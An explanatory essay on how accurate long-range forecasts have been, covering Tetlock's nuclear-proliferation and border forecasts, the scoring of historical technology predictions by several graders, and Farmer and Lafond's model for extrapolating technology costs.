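Experts on proliferation clearly did better than the generalists, while experts on borders did slightly worse, by a margin too small to mean anything. At 25 years, both experts and generalists still beat the base-rate rule on both subjects. The experts' error was half the rule's on proliferation but only about 12% smaller on borders. The forecast horizon for these questions was therefore at least 25 years, though forecasts about borders had little skill left by then.

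Error grew by about 0.002 a year for proliferation and 0.005 a year for borders. Part of this growth came from having more to get wrong, since more countries change in 25 years than in five, rather than from fading knowledge. The base-rate rule's error also rose, by 0.08 for both subjects. The proliferation experts improved relative to that rule as lead time grew. At five years they just matched it, because the only change in any five-year window was Pakistan's test, so a forecaster who expected no change was almost always right.

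The AUC scores, which Tetlock and colleagues published in a reply to commentators, show a similar pattern. For proliferation, the experts' score fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, and the generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. For borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Even the five-year border forecasts scored lower than the 25-year proliferation forecasts.

The experts did better than the generalists mainly on resolution, scoring 0.046 against 0.023. Both groups had almost perfect calibration. On average, experts gave the countries that went on to test a bomb a 72% chance of doing so within 25 years, and gave the others 9%. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. When experts put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

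In an explanation that survives from 1997, one forecaster wrote that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring", and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues picked this example because it turned out so well, but they say that the experts' forecasts as a whole fit the same reasoning.

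Forecasters also allowed fairly sensibly for the way risk builds up over time, though most who started at 10% or more raised their figures too little for the longer periods. The proliferation experts came closest to what a constant risk implies. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy at every lead time, most of all at 25 years.

### Scoring the forecasts against other histories

Tetlock and colleagues tested whether the experts would have scored badly if history had gone differently, as a skeptic might argue it easily could have. They changed some of the outcomes and scored the same forecasts again. To choose the changes, they first asked colleagues which alternatives since 1997 had been reasonably plausible, and an Iranian nuclear bomb was the only one to emerge.

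Iran shows how the rescoring works. On average, experts gave it a 52% chance of testing a nuclear bomb within 25 years, and generalists gave it 46%. Iran did not test one, so a forecast of 52% scores 0.27 and one of 46% scores 0.21. Lower scores are better, so the experts did slightly worse on this question. If Iran had tested a bomb, the scores would have been 0.23 and 0.29, and the experts would have done better. Across all the questions, the experts' advantage was 0.40 standard deviations using the actual outcome and 0.43 when Iran was counted as having tested a bomb.

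The researchers then imagined an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya got the bomb as well. Everybody's scores became much worse, but the experts kept an advantage of 0.36. This doesn't quite fit the later reply, where Tetlock and colleagues say the advantage would "vanish fast" if an Iranian bomb set off a chain reaction "in the Arab world and beyond". For the advantage to vanish, the chain would have to reach well beyond those four countries, perhaps to Taiwan, to which experts gave 1% and generalists 7%.

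The result was reversed for another question from 1997, the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts put it at 5% over ten years and 11% over 25, while the generalists put it at 13% and 18%. This didn't happen, so the experts scored better, with an average of 0.01 against 0.06. If it had happened by 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. If it had first happened between 2007 and 2022, the experts would still have done worse, but by less.

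Tetlock and colleagues point out that this result was inevitable, because whoever gives a disaster the lower probability scores worse if it happens. They suggest scoring forecasts of catastrophes with the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If a war breaks out, forecasters who gave it 1% and 5% get nearly the same Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.90, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 3.0. Logarithmic scoring therefore gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a small risk.

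The absence of a war is also weak evidence about how likely one was. If the true risk had been 5% a year, the world would still have had a 28% chance of avoiding war for 25 years. The experts who gave 11% may have judged the danger well or been lucky.

The researchers rescored the border forecasts as if Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had all broken away. Scores got slightly worse, and experts and generalists still did not differ significantly.

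### How far to trust the result

The study has very few events. All five successes on proliferation came from three countries, and Pakistan's tests in 1998 followed India's within weeks, so they are closer to two independent events than to five. The study's 126 combinations of country, survey and lead time are not independent, because a country that got the bomb within ten years also got it within 25. The statistical test behind the experts' advantage treats them as if they were, so the result is less certain than its p-value of less than 0.001 implies.

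One figure in the reply by Tetlock and colleagues is based on a single country. They say that a government which acted whenever experts gave a five-year probability of at least 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with false alarms in only 4% of the other cases. Pakistan was the only country to go nuclear in a five-year window, and 11 experts had judged it, so the 82% means that nine of them gave it a probability of at least 30%.

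Long-range forecasts also tend to fail together. The research organisation Rethink Priorities notes that the COVID-19 pandemic probably affected many forecasts made in 2015 on quite different subjects. Even a large set of forecasts covering the same 25 years is therefore in some ways a single observation.

Forecasters answered on a coarse scale of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and were told to enter zero for any probability they thought was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. This hardly affects the Brier scores, since answering 0% instead of 4% changes a score by at most 0.0016 when the event doesn't happen. But it hides whether experts could tell remote possibilities from practical impossibilities, which matters a great deal for rare disasters.

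The choice of subjects is a larger problem for anyone who wants a general answer. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, with 5% to 25% of cases changing over 25 years, to give forecasters a fair chance. Skeptics can say that any newspaper reader could have predicted that Sweden and Brazil would not get the bomb. The researchers answer that the experts' advantage remained when they counted only the three countries that did get it, and when they added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. Counting only those three is a poor test because it rewards anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. The wider set is more persuasive because it includes countries that many people feared would get the bomb but never did.

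The study's projections beyond 25 years deserve less trust. The researchers fitted a curve to the error at three lead times and extended it. On that curve, forecasts about borders become no better than saying 50% to everything just after 50 years, while forecasts by proliferation experts are still better than that after a century. But saying 50% is too easy a standard for proliferation. If the past rate continued, about 22% of candidate countries would have the bomb after 50 years, and someone who said 22% for every country would have an error score of 0.17, compared with 0.25 for saying 50%.

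Before this study, the evidence for skill at forecasting 25 years ahead was anecdotal, and a strict skeptic would have predicted no skill at all. In the study, one group of specialists, working in a hurry, did considerably better than a baseline that used hindsight. That is enough to reject the claim that nobody can forecast any non-obvious development ten years ahead, but not enough to show how often such skill occurs.

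### Why the experts did better on one subject

Three political scientists published commentaries on the study, and all tried to explain why expertise helped in forecasting which countries would build nuclear weapons but not which borders would change. According to the reply by Tetlock and colleagues, Treisman (2024), in *What is predictable?*, proposed that the value of expertise depends on how regular the causes are. Everyone forecasts well when causes are very regular, and nobody does when they are very irregular. Specialists have an advantage in between, where there are patterns that outsiders don't know. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, but a border can change for many different reasons. Treisman also gave the effect of economic development on democracy as an example of something that is easier to forecast in the distant future than in the near future.

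Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, puts more weight on technical knowledge. He thinks people who follow Iran's nuclear programme in the news will miss or misread important details and underestimate how hard it is to make a weapon. Border disputes are easier for an outsider to understand.

Etel Solingen suggested that the generalists relied too much on one theory. Many scholars at the time thought that states must ultimately defend themselves, so those that could build a bomb eventually would. The forecasts give her suggestion some support. The generalists gave higher probabilities than the experts to six of the eight non-nuclear states that the theory would single out, including Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, and lower probabilities to the three countries that did test a bomb. The experts seem to have paid more attention to what held governments back,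 such as sanctions and domestic politics.

Poast also objects to yes-or-no forecasts in general, because a good theory predicts what will happen under certain conditions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved. Because NATO expanded instead, Poast considers the forecast quite accurate. But the condition never came about, so events didn't test the forecast. Tetlock and colleagues do accept Poast's wider point that a government would rather know what would raise or lower the chance of an Iranian bomb than be told only that it is 30%.

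### Whether technology is more like bombs or borders

Nuclear proliferation is partly a question about technology. A nuclear programme takes years, needs particular equipment and follows known physics, so specialists can often see how far it has got. Forecasting whether a country will build a known type of reactor, or launch its own astronauts, is similar in many ways. Tetlock similarly says in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that people can predict some long-term things if there is a very strong science base for them. He mentions climate change and, to some degree, population, though he finds the spread of population forecasts surprisingly wide.

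Questions about who will own a technology, or whether a government will ban it, seem more like questions about border changes, because each outcome can come about in too many ways for specialists to learn a reliable pattern. Specialists' forecasts might beat the base rate for a decade or two but be no better than an informed outsider's.

New inventions differ from both subjects in this study. The atomic bomb was more than forty years old in 1988, so the forecasters didn't have to foresee a discovery, and the researchers gave them the list of candidates. Someone forecasting the technology of 2050 also has to come up with the candidates. Many technologies change far more in 25 years than the slow variables in this study, so forecasting skill may fade sooner.

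Tetlock has tried to get around the long wait for results by asking experts for early signs of a distant outcome. In 2015, experts considered whether there would be widespread autonomous robotic warfare by 2025. They judged that a Boston Dynamics robot was 2.5 times as likely to complete an army navigation course by 2020 if the world was heading for such warfare as if it was not. If the robot had succeeded, a forecaster who had given the scenario a 20% chance, or odds of one to four, would have multiplied those odds by 2.5 and arrived at 38%. The 2.5 is itself an expert's guess, and Tetlock doesn't claim that the figures are correct.

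Nuclear weapons also show that forecasting what people can build is different from forecasting what they will build. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might eventually be 25 or more nuclear powers. Sixty years later there were nine, although many more countries had the money and engineers to build the weapons. A forecaster who looked only at technical ability would have predicted far too many nuclear powers, and the same approach could lead to a similar mistake with other expensive or dangerous technologies.

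## Old technology forecasts checked against what happened

Tetlock's forecasters gave probabilities in answer to carefully worded questions written by other people. Most old technology forecasts are sentences in books and government reports, usually without a probability, and their writers rarely planned to check them. Several people have counted, decades later, how many of these forecasts came true. Published hit rates range from 3% to 100%, and much of the difference comes from the choice of forecasts and the rules for grading them.

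### The main collections

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002), eight people with scientific backgrounds rated each innovation from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 meant that the innovation had arrived, a 3 that it might still arrive, and a 4 or 5 that the forecast was wrong or absurd (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% did. The widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes were among the best rated, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining were among the worst.

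Earlier forecasts had a similar record. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so.

Fye and colleagues published a larger study in 2013, based on about 300 technology forecasts that a consulting firm had checked for the US Defense Department. Open Philanthropy then paid the same firm to look only at forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and to include subjects such as population and energy. For the resulting report, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins and her team took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could establish the outcome of 435. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the lead time before or after the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could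 be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. If the forecasters had given a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%.

Kott and Perconti (2018) judged forecasts of military technology more favourably. They had experts assess forecasts that several writers had made in the 1990s for around 2020, and found them quite accurate overall.

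Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well people had forecast things somewhat like advances in AI. He asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to score the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, most of them for 30 to 50 years ahead or more. He chose these three because they had thought hard about the future and weren't famous for having been right. Excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, Asimov and Clarke were right a little under half the time and Heinlein about a quarter. Karnofsky, who discussed the results in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), was fairly pleased with them.

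The software engineer Dan Luu was far less impressed by futurists. He took names from a Wikipedia list of futurists and counted a prediction as correct only if it was true as written. Of those he could score, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% of his predictions correct. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

| Checked by | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
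|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Americans, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations, 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts, ten or more years ahead | Within 30% of the lead time, or in the stated range | 35% |
| Karnofsky | Asimov and Clarke | Clearly right, with near misses left out | A little under 50% |
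| Luu | 59 predictions by Kurzweil | True as written | 7% |

### One record, several scores

Different graders can give the same forecasts very different scores, so the table doesn't establish that Asimov was about six times as accurate as Kurzweil. The way partial hits are counted can by itself change the result a lot. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own forecasts for the coming year, recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the ten forecasts it made in 2025. Its hit rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses, 45% if they count as half, 70% if they count as hits, and 40% if they are left out.

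Peter Diamandis, who founded an educational organisation with Kurzweil, wrote that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions had been correct and another 12 "essentially correct", or 86% in total. Luu found 59 predictions he was willing to grade in the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, and counted four as right.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree even about how to combine other people's ratings. Volunteers from the website LessWrong rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, each on a five-step scale from true to false. Karnofsky pooled all the individual ratings, 12% of which were "true", and looked at the balance between favourable and unfavourable ones. He called Kurzweil's record something between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, and only three of the 105 averages were closest to "true". Because the volunteers chose which predictions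 to rate, pooling gives extra weight to those that more people rated, so Luu is right that the 12% doesn't measure the share of predictions that came true.

Luu also disputes the scores for the three novelists. Arb sorted predictions into clearly right, clearly wrong, and ambiguous or near misses. Karnofsky dropped the last group, whereas Luu would drop only the ambiguous ones and count near misses as misses, which lowers the scores substantially. Some of the "clearly right" predictions hardly seem to be predictions. One is a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to be interesting, and another is only that something "may well" happen. But Luu accepts that the novelists did much better than the futurists he graded, even with near misses counted as misses.

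Decades after Heinlein made his predictions for 2000, reviewers disagreed about their accuracy. Justin Rye went through them in 1997 and found them laughably inaccurate. Wright reviewed them again in *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions* and found them on the whole "both bold and accurate".

Strict yes-or-no scoring also treats a forecast of a technology that arrived late the same as a forecast of one that never arrived. Luu marks Kurzweil's prediction of translating telephones by the early 2000s as simply wrong, though the technology did come later. In one case, Luu gives a second, more lenient score. He graded nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, at 4.5 out of nine as written, but at seven or eight if Yegge gets credit for the right general direction.

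A panel of judges doesn't remove the difficulty. Albright's judges differed greatly over how many of the hundred innovations had happened, and the pass mark was strict. If seven of the eight judges gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, it failed with an average of 2.125, even though nearly all of them thought it had come true.

### A data store with "wide access"

Vague wording lets a grader choose both whether and when a forecast came true. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a set of forecasts by experts. One was that a central data storage facility "with wide access", for general or specialised information retrieval, would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy points out that the growth of the internet could make this forecast true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means access for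 thousands, millions or billions of people.

If thousands are enough, early computer networks met the description in the 1970s, and the forecast was right. If it takes millions, the date is around 1990, and the forecast was only just right. If it takes billions, the date is about 2010, and the forecast was nearly twenty years too early. A grader who insists on the word "central" could say the forecast has never come true, because data on the internet is stored on a huge number of separate machines.

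Each of these readings is defensible. The experts of 1964 probably didn't have a number of users in mind, so asking what they meant may not help. Graders who admire the experts will tend to choose the 1970s, though others can choose 2010.

Forecasts with exact numbers leave less room for interpretation, but the grader still has to decide how close is close enough. One forecast from 1972 said that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, then about 327 parts per million, would reach 380 by 2000. It had reached about 370 by then, so the forecast overestimated the increase by roughly a quarter. The concentration reached 380 in about 2005, and being five years late on a forecast made 28 years ahead is well within the limit for success under the 30% rule.

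Treating every forecast as a prediction of a date also leads to strange results. Mullins left 12 failed forecasts out of her statistical tests because their dates were so far off. According to the dates in her list, five of those 12 had come true before anyone made them. For example, she lists a 1967 forecast about the population in 2000 as fulfilled in 1965. The forecasters may have expected a condition to hold in 2000, while the graders looked for the first year in which it did.

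### Missing probabilities, baselines and incentives

Hit rates would be hard to interpret even if everyone agreed on which forecasts came true. Open Philanthropy's 2019 review of long-range forecasting gives several reasons, including that forecasters hardly ever said how confident they were. A 45% hit rate is perfect calibration for someone who gave every item a 45% chance, but very poor calibration for someone who was nearly sure of them all.

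Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception. They wrote that for each of their hundred innovations, somebody responsible could argue that it was very likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser thinks it more likely that they expected 90–95% of the items to happen than that they meant only that most had a good chance. His reason is that they followed the list with a second one of "less likely" possibilities, to which they gave odds of between one to five and five to one. Five to one is 83%, so the first hundred must have seemed likelier than that. If they gave each item 92.5% and 45% happened, their Brier score is about 0.47, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50%.

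However, they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. With that disclaimer, they could describe a hundred innovations as very likely and take credit for those that happened, without counting the rest as failed predictions.

There is usually no baseline either. Nobody polled other informed people in 1967 about the same hundred innovations, so we can't tell how many of the 45 or so successes were obvious at the time. Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 out of 23 public bets, but mostly against people who had made extreme claims. Luu similarly notes that Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as that the economy wouldn't collapse. The State of AI Report forecasts only one year ahead, and the 59 forecasts in its 2018 to 2024 editions have a hit rate of 53%, or 59% with half credit for partial hits. That is not much above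 Albright's figure for 33 years. The similar rates don't show that technology is nearly as predictable over 33 years as over one, because the report deliberately chooses events that are unlikely in any given year.

Mullins tried to supply a baseline by modelling a random guess. She assumed that a guesser picks any lead time from one to 36 years and that the event is equally likely to happen in each year of a 59-year period. Such a guess would succeed 21% of the time under the 30% rule, 8% with a tolerance of 10%, and 60% with a tolerance of 100%. Open Philanthropy doesn't find this model convincing, and there is good reason to agree. Someone in 1969 guessing a city's population in 2000 wouldn't have chosen at random, because they could have extended its past growth.

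Mullins's test doesn't support her conclusion that every forecasting method beat a guess. She assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, then looked for evidence that it was worse. Expert judgment passed with a success rate of 17%, compared with 21% for guessing, because 58 forecasts were too few to prove that it was worse.

Forecasters also had little reason to aim for accuracy. Open Philanthropy found no sign that the organisers or funders of even the best-known exercises had ever checked the forecasts afterwards. A futurist may gain more from a striking prediction than from a correct one, and can often revise it later without much embarrassment. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by claiming that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When this didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

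### Famous hits and misses

Famous forecasts don't show how often a typical forecast succeeds, because people remember them for being so right or so wrong. People who argue about long-range forecasting still often trade such examples instead of counting how many forecasts came true. One side mentions Bill Gates's 1995 memo on the importance of the internet, and the other mentions his colleague Steve Ballmer's later claim that the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share.

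Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to advertise, and hardly anyone will look up the other 480. With enough forecasters, some will also have impressive records by luck alone. If a thousand people each make five predictions with an even chance of success, about 31 will get all five right.

The same problem affects Luu's own comparison of futurists with people who have deep technical knowledge. He took the futurists from someone else's list, but chose Gates, Yegge and the other successful forecasters from memory because he already thought they had done well. He acknowledges that this may bias the result. Karnofsky's choice of three novelists is better in this respect, but three is a small sample, and writers whose ideas about the future seemed silly by the 1960s might not have become so famous.

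### What will exist and when it will arrive

Forecasters are commonly thought to be better at saying what will exist than when. *Futurism's Track Record*, a short essay by someone who had read many old predictions, gives the impression that futurists have been far more accurate than educated people in general about what would be feasible, but often too optimistic about dates. Mullins's figures offer some support for the first half of this. Of the 423 forecasts in her main analysis, 236 (56%) had come true by the time of the study, 152 of them close enough to the predicted date and the other 84 too early or too late.

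Forecasts of what will happen have an advantage over forecasts of when, because an event with no deadline has longer to happen. A forecast from 1964 had more than fifty years to come true if its date is ignored, and much less if the date counts. Forecasts judged without dates will therefore always look more accurate, and they will look even more accurate after another fifty years.

The figures on dates seem to contradict the second half of the common view. Mullins found that, among forecasts that came true, events were about as likely to come early as late, and the experts were on average six years too pessimistic. But she could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened. Gordon and Helmer's experts made most of the expert forecasts, and about two thirds of the expert forecasts in her main analysis hadn't come true. If a technology still doesn't exist decades after its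 predicted date, the forecaster was too optimistic, but the average leaves that error out. Forecasters could therefore be too optimistic overall even though the errors Mullins could measure balance out.

How people will use a technology seems harder to forecast than the technology itself. Wise found that predictions of the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of technological change. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998), a look back at Kahn and Wiener's work, gives the example of automated grocery stores, which had become technically possible but which shoppers didn't want.

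### Computing and other fields

Albright divided the hundred innovations into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, while no other field had a success rate much above 50%. He thinks this is because computers and communications were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and these trends continued. Kott and Perconti also found that, in military technology, forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than forecasts about physical effects.

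A less flattering explanation is that Kahn and Wiener were optimistic about nearly everything. According to Kay, anyone who had projected the pace of the 1960s forward would have expected too much from new materials, transport and medicines, and too little only from electronics. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 is correct even if it arrives in 1980, so optimism did not hurt their accuracy in electronics. They seem to have been about equally confident in all nine fields. If so, their confidence gave no sign that the computing forecasts were more reliable than the rest, which became clear only in Albright's later review.

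A reader in 1967 would have needed to know which trends would last. Albright suggests looking for technologies whose costs have long been falling, which is sensible, but he got the idea from the same hundred forecasts it explains. Kurzweil later applied much the same idea to computers, and his forecasts did badly. Luu says Kurzweil assumed ever faster growth in computing power when undergraduate courses were already teaching that the usual sources of improvement were running out.

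Mullins doesn't report computing separately. Her figure for technology as a whole is 37%, close to the 41% for population and about twice the 19% for the economy. In her data, only the economy differs from the other fields by clearly more than chance would explain.

### Lead time, method and expertise

The two studies by the same firm had different results on whether accuracy falls as lead time grows. Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones. Mullins, who had no forecasts shorter than ten years, found that accuracy hardly changed with lead time, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years, and 37% at more than 20.

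These steady figures are misleading, because the 30% rule allows a larger error at longer lead times. By Mullins's calculation, a random guess succeeds 12% of the time at a ten-year lead time and 32% of the time at 30 years. The forecasters succeeded almost three times as often as a random guesser at ten years, but only slightly more often at 30. Her guesser is a poor baseline, so these ratios are rough. But they suggest that skill fell with lead time, as Fye and colleagues found, and that the looser 30% rule hid the decline.

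Forecasts based on numbers also did better in both studies. In Mullins's collection, forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, those from computer models 38%, scenarios 30%, and expert judgment 16%. The gap between trends and expert judgment would be too large to be due to chance if the forecasts were independent and otherwise similar, but they aren't. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from the RAND study of 1964, which predicted things like general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases. Two of the three documents that used numerical trends were a United Nations projection of urban and rural population and a NASA report on space. Growing cities are easier to predict than new vaccines, whatever the method, so these figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the method.

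The low score for expert judgment is also weak evidence about whether knowledge of a subject helps, since the people at NASA who extended the trends were presumably experts as well. Wise tested this more directly and found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. Luu believes that detailed knowledge separates good forecasters from bad ones, but his evidence comes from people he picked for their success. Tetlock's specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so Wise and Luu may each be right about some subjects.

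## Extrapolating the cost and performance of technologies

In Mullins's collection, forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded three times as often as those based on expert judgment, but forecasters had used the two methods on different subjects. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) provides a fairer test by applying one method to cost records for 53 products, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and milk. It also derives a formula for how large the errors should be at each lead time, which lets a forecaster put a range around a trend.

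One forecasting method extends Moore's law from the number of transistors on a chip to the cost of almost anything. Forecasters who use it assume that the cost of an improving technology, adjusted for inflation, falls by roughly the same percentage every year.

### Drift and shocks

Equal percentage changes become equal steps if we take logarithms. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, the model is

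y next year = y this year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shocks are random and average zero, and their standard deviation, K, is the volatility. For the transistor, Farmer and Lafond give a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. Since e^(−0.50) is 0.61, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% in an average year. It fell by 23% in a year one standard deviation worse than average and by 52% in a year one standard deviation better.

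In this model, shocks have a permanent effect on cost. If a shortage of materials makes a product 20% more expensive than expected, the next year's fall starts from that higher cost. Earlier studies usually fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and expected costs that deviated from the line to return to it. Farmer and Lafond instead start from the latest cost, which they say gives more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short lead times.

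Nobody knows the true drift, so the forecaster estimates it from m past yearly changes. The estimate is the total change over those years divided by m, which means that it depends only on the first and last costs in the record. She then adds τ times this estimate to the latest logarithm, where τ is the lead time in years. The expected squared error, in units of the squared volatility that she estimates from the same record, is

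((m − 1) ÷ (m − 3)) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the second bracket comes from future shocks. Each year adds another shock, and the typical size of their total grows with the square root of time. This part would remain even if she knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m comes from her error in estimating the drift. She repeats that error every year, so after ten years it is ten times as large, and its square is a hundred times as large. A longer record makes this term smaller. The fraction at the front is there because she must also estimate the volatility. It is 2 for a record of five changes and close to 1 for a long one.

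The two terms in the bracket are equal when the lead time is as long as the record. Over shorter lead times, new shocks cause most of the forecast error, and over longer ones, errors in the estimated trend do.

The transistor record covers 38 years, or 37 yearly changes. For a forecast ten years ahead, the formula gives (36/34) × (10 + 100/37), or about 13.5. The square root is 3.67, and multiplying it by the volatility gives 0.88. One standard deviation is therefore a factor of e^0.88, or 2.4. The expected fall in cost is e^5, or about 150-fold, so the forecast is that a transistor will probably be between 60 and 360 times cheaper after ten years.

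If the drift and volatility are the same but the forecast is based on only five past changes, the typical error is a factor of 6.4, and the range is 23 to 950 times cheaper.

| Lead time | Expected fall in cost | Typical error, 37 past changes | Typical error, 5 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6-fold | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 1.5 |
| 5 years | 12-fold | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 2.9 |
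| 10 years | 150-fold | Factor of 2.4 | Factor of 6.4 |
| 20 years | 22,000-fold | Factor of 3.9 | Factor of 30 |

A manufacturer who can tolerate a typical error of 2.4 can plan ten years ahead with the long record, but less than four years ahead with the short one.

### When a trend beats "no change"

These errors look large, but a forecaster who predicts no change will also do badly. She faces the same future shocks and misses the drift entirely, so her expected squared error is K²τ + μ²τ². Someone who extends the trend has an expected squared error of K²τ + K²τ²/m. The trend is the better forecast whenever

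m > (K ÷ μ)²

The lead time cancels out. If the drift is constant, a trend that beats "no change" at one year also beats it at fifty, because the error of the "no change" forecast grows at least as fast as the trend's. One past change is enough for the transistor, and three are enough for solar panels, which have a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Aluminium has a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.08, so a forecaster needs more than 16 past changes for its trend to beat "no change".

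With this baseline, the forecast horizon depends on how long the drift lasts. Farmer and Lafond offer the trend as a benchmark for other forecasting methods.

### The hindcast

Farmer and Lafond tested the method with a hindcast. For every possible year in each technology's record, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast the cost in each later year. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They used only five changes for each estimate to leave more years for testing.

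The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks tend to persist, so one year of unusually fast progress often follows another. When Farmer and Lafond assumed that 63% of each year's random disturbance carries over into the next, the predicted errors closely matched the real ones at nearly every lead time. For the transistor, this assumption raises the typical error of a ten-year forecast from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 3.3. It also roughly doubles the number of past changes needed for extrapolating a trend to be more accurate than assuming no change.

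They chose 63% to produce the match, so it is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. Estimating the carry-over directly from the cost records gives only about 25%, and with that figure the predicted distribution of errors doesn't fit. Short records give poor estimates, so the two figures may not conflict. But the higher one could also be compensating for something missing from the model, such as drifts that change. A single number does fit 20 different lead times, which is still some evidence for the model.

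Two other results help in judging whether trends last. When forecasts used longer records, up to 16 past changes, the errors shrank roughly as expected if the drift were constant. At longer lead times, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though for lead times up to 11 years the difference could easily be due to chance.

There is less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because forecasts for the same technology overlap and most come from the technologies with the longest records. Going by the record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts are about American milk. At a lead time of 20 years there are 121 forecasts, from only nine technologies, and 54 of them are about milk. Farmer and Lafond used simulations to allow for the overlap, and the general pattern held when they gave each technology equal weight or removed half of the technologies at random.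 Even so, the evidence is much better for forecasts five years ahead than for those 20 years ahead.

### Costs and dates

Technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, and this formula accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. They had no prior reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

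A fast-improving technology therefore tends to have a wide range of possible costs at a given date. But the date at which it reaches a given cost can be easier to predict, because a fast trend soon makes up for a bad year. With the carry-over included, a ten-year forecast for the transistor has a typical error of 1.18 in the logarithm of cost. That logarithm falls by 0.50 a year, so the error equals about 2.4 years of progress. The error for solar panels is smaller, at about 0.75, but their logarithm falls by only 0.10 a year, so the error equals seven or eight years of progress.

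The same model can give the probability of an event. Suppose that a rival technology costs a third as much as solar panels and its cost never changes. The chance that solar has become cheaper is 10% after five years, 50% after about 11 and 78% after 20, so a forecaster can be fairly confident that solar will become cheaper but have little idea when.

### Solar prices since 2013

Farmer and Lafond published a forecast of the cost of solar modules, which are finished panels without their mountings and wiring. In 2013 a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Their parameters imply a median of $0.30 per watt for 2023, in 2013 dollars, with a one-standard-deviation range of $0.15 to $0.62 and a 95% range of about $0.07 to $1.29.

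*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the cost of solar modules in 2023 at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about 23 cents per watt in 2013 dollars. The median forecast was therefore about 30% too high, and on the forecast trend solar would have reached that cost two or three years late. A forecast of no change would have been three and a half times the actual cost.

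This result supports the trend but is a weak test of the 95% range, because the top of the range is 18 times the bottom and hardly any plausible price would have fallen outside it. Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

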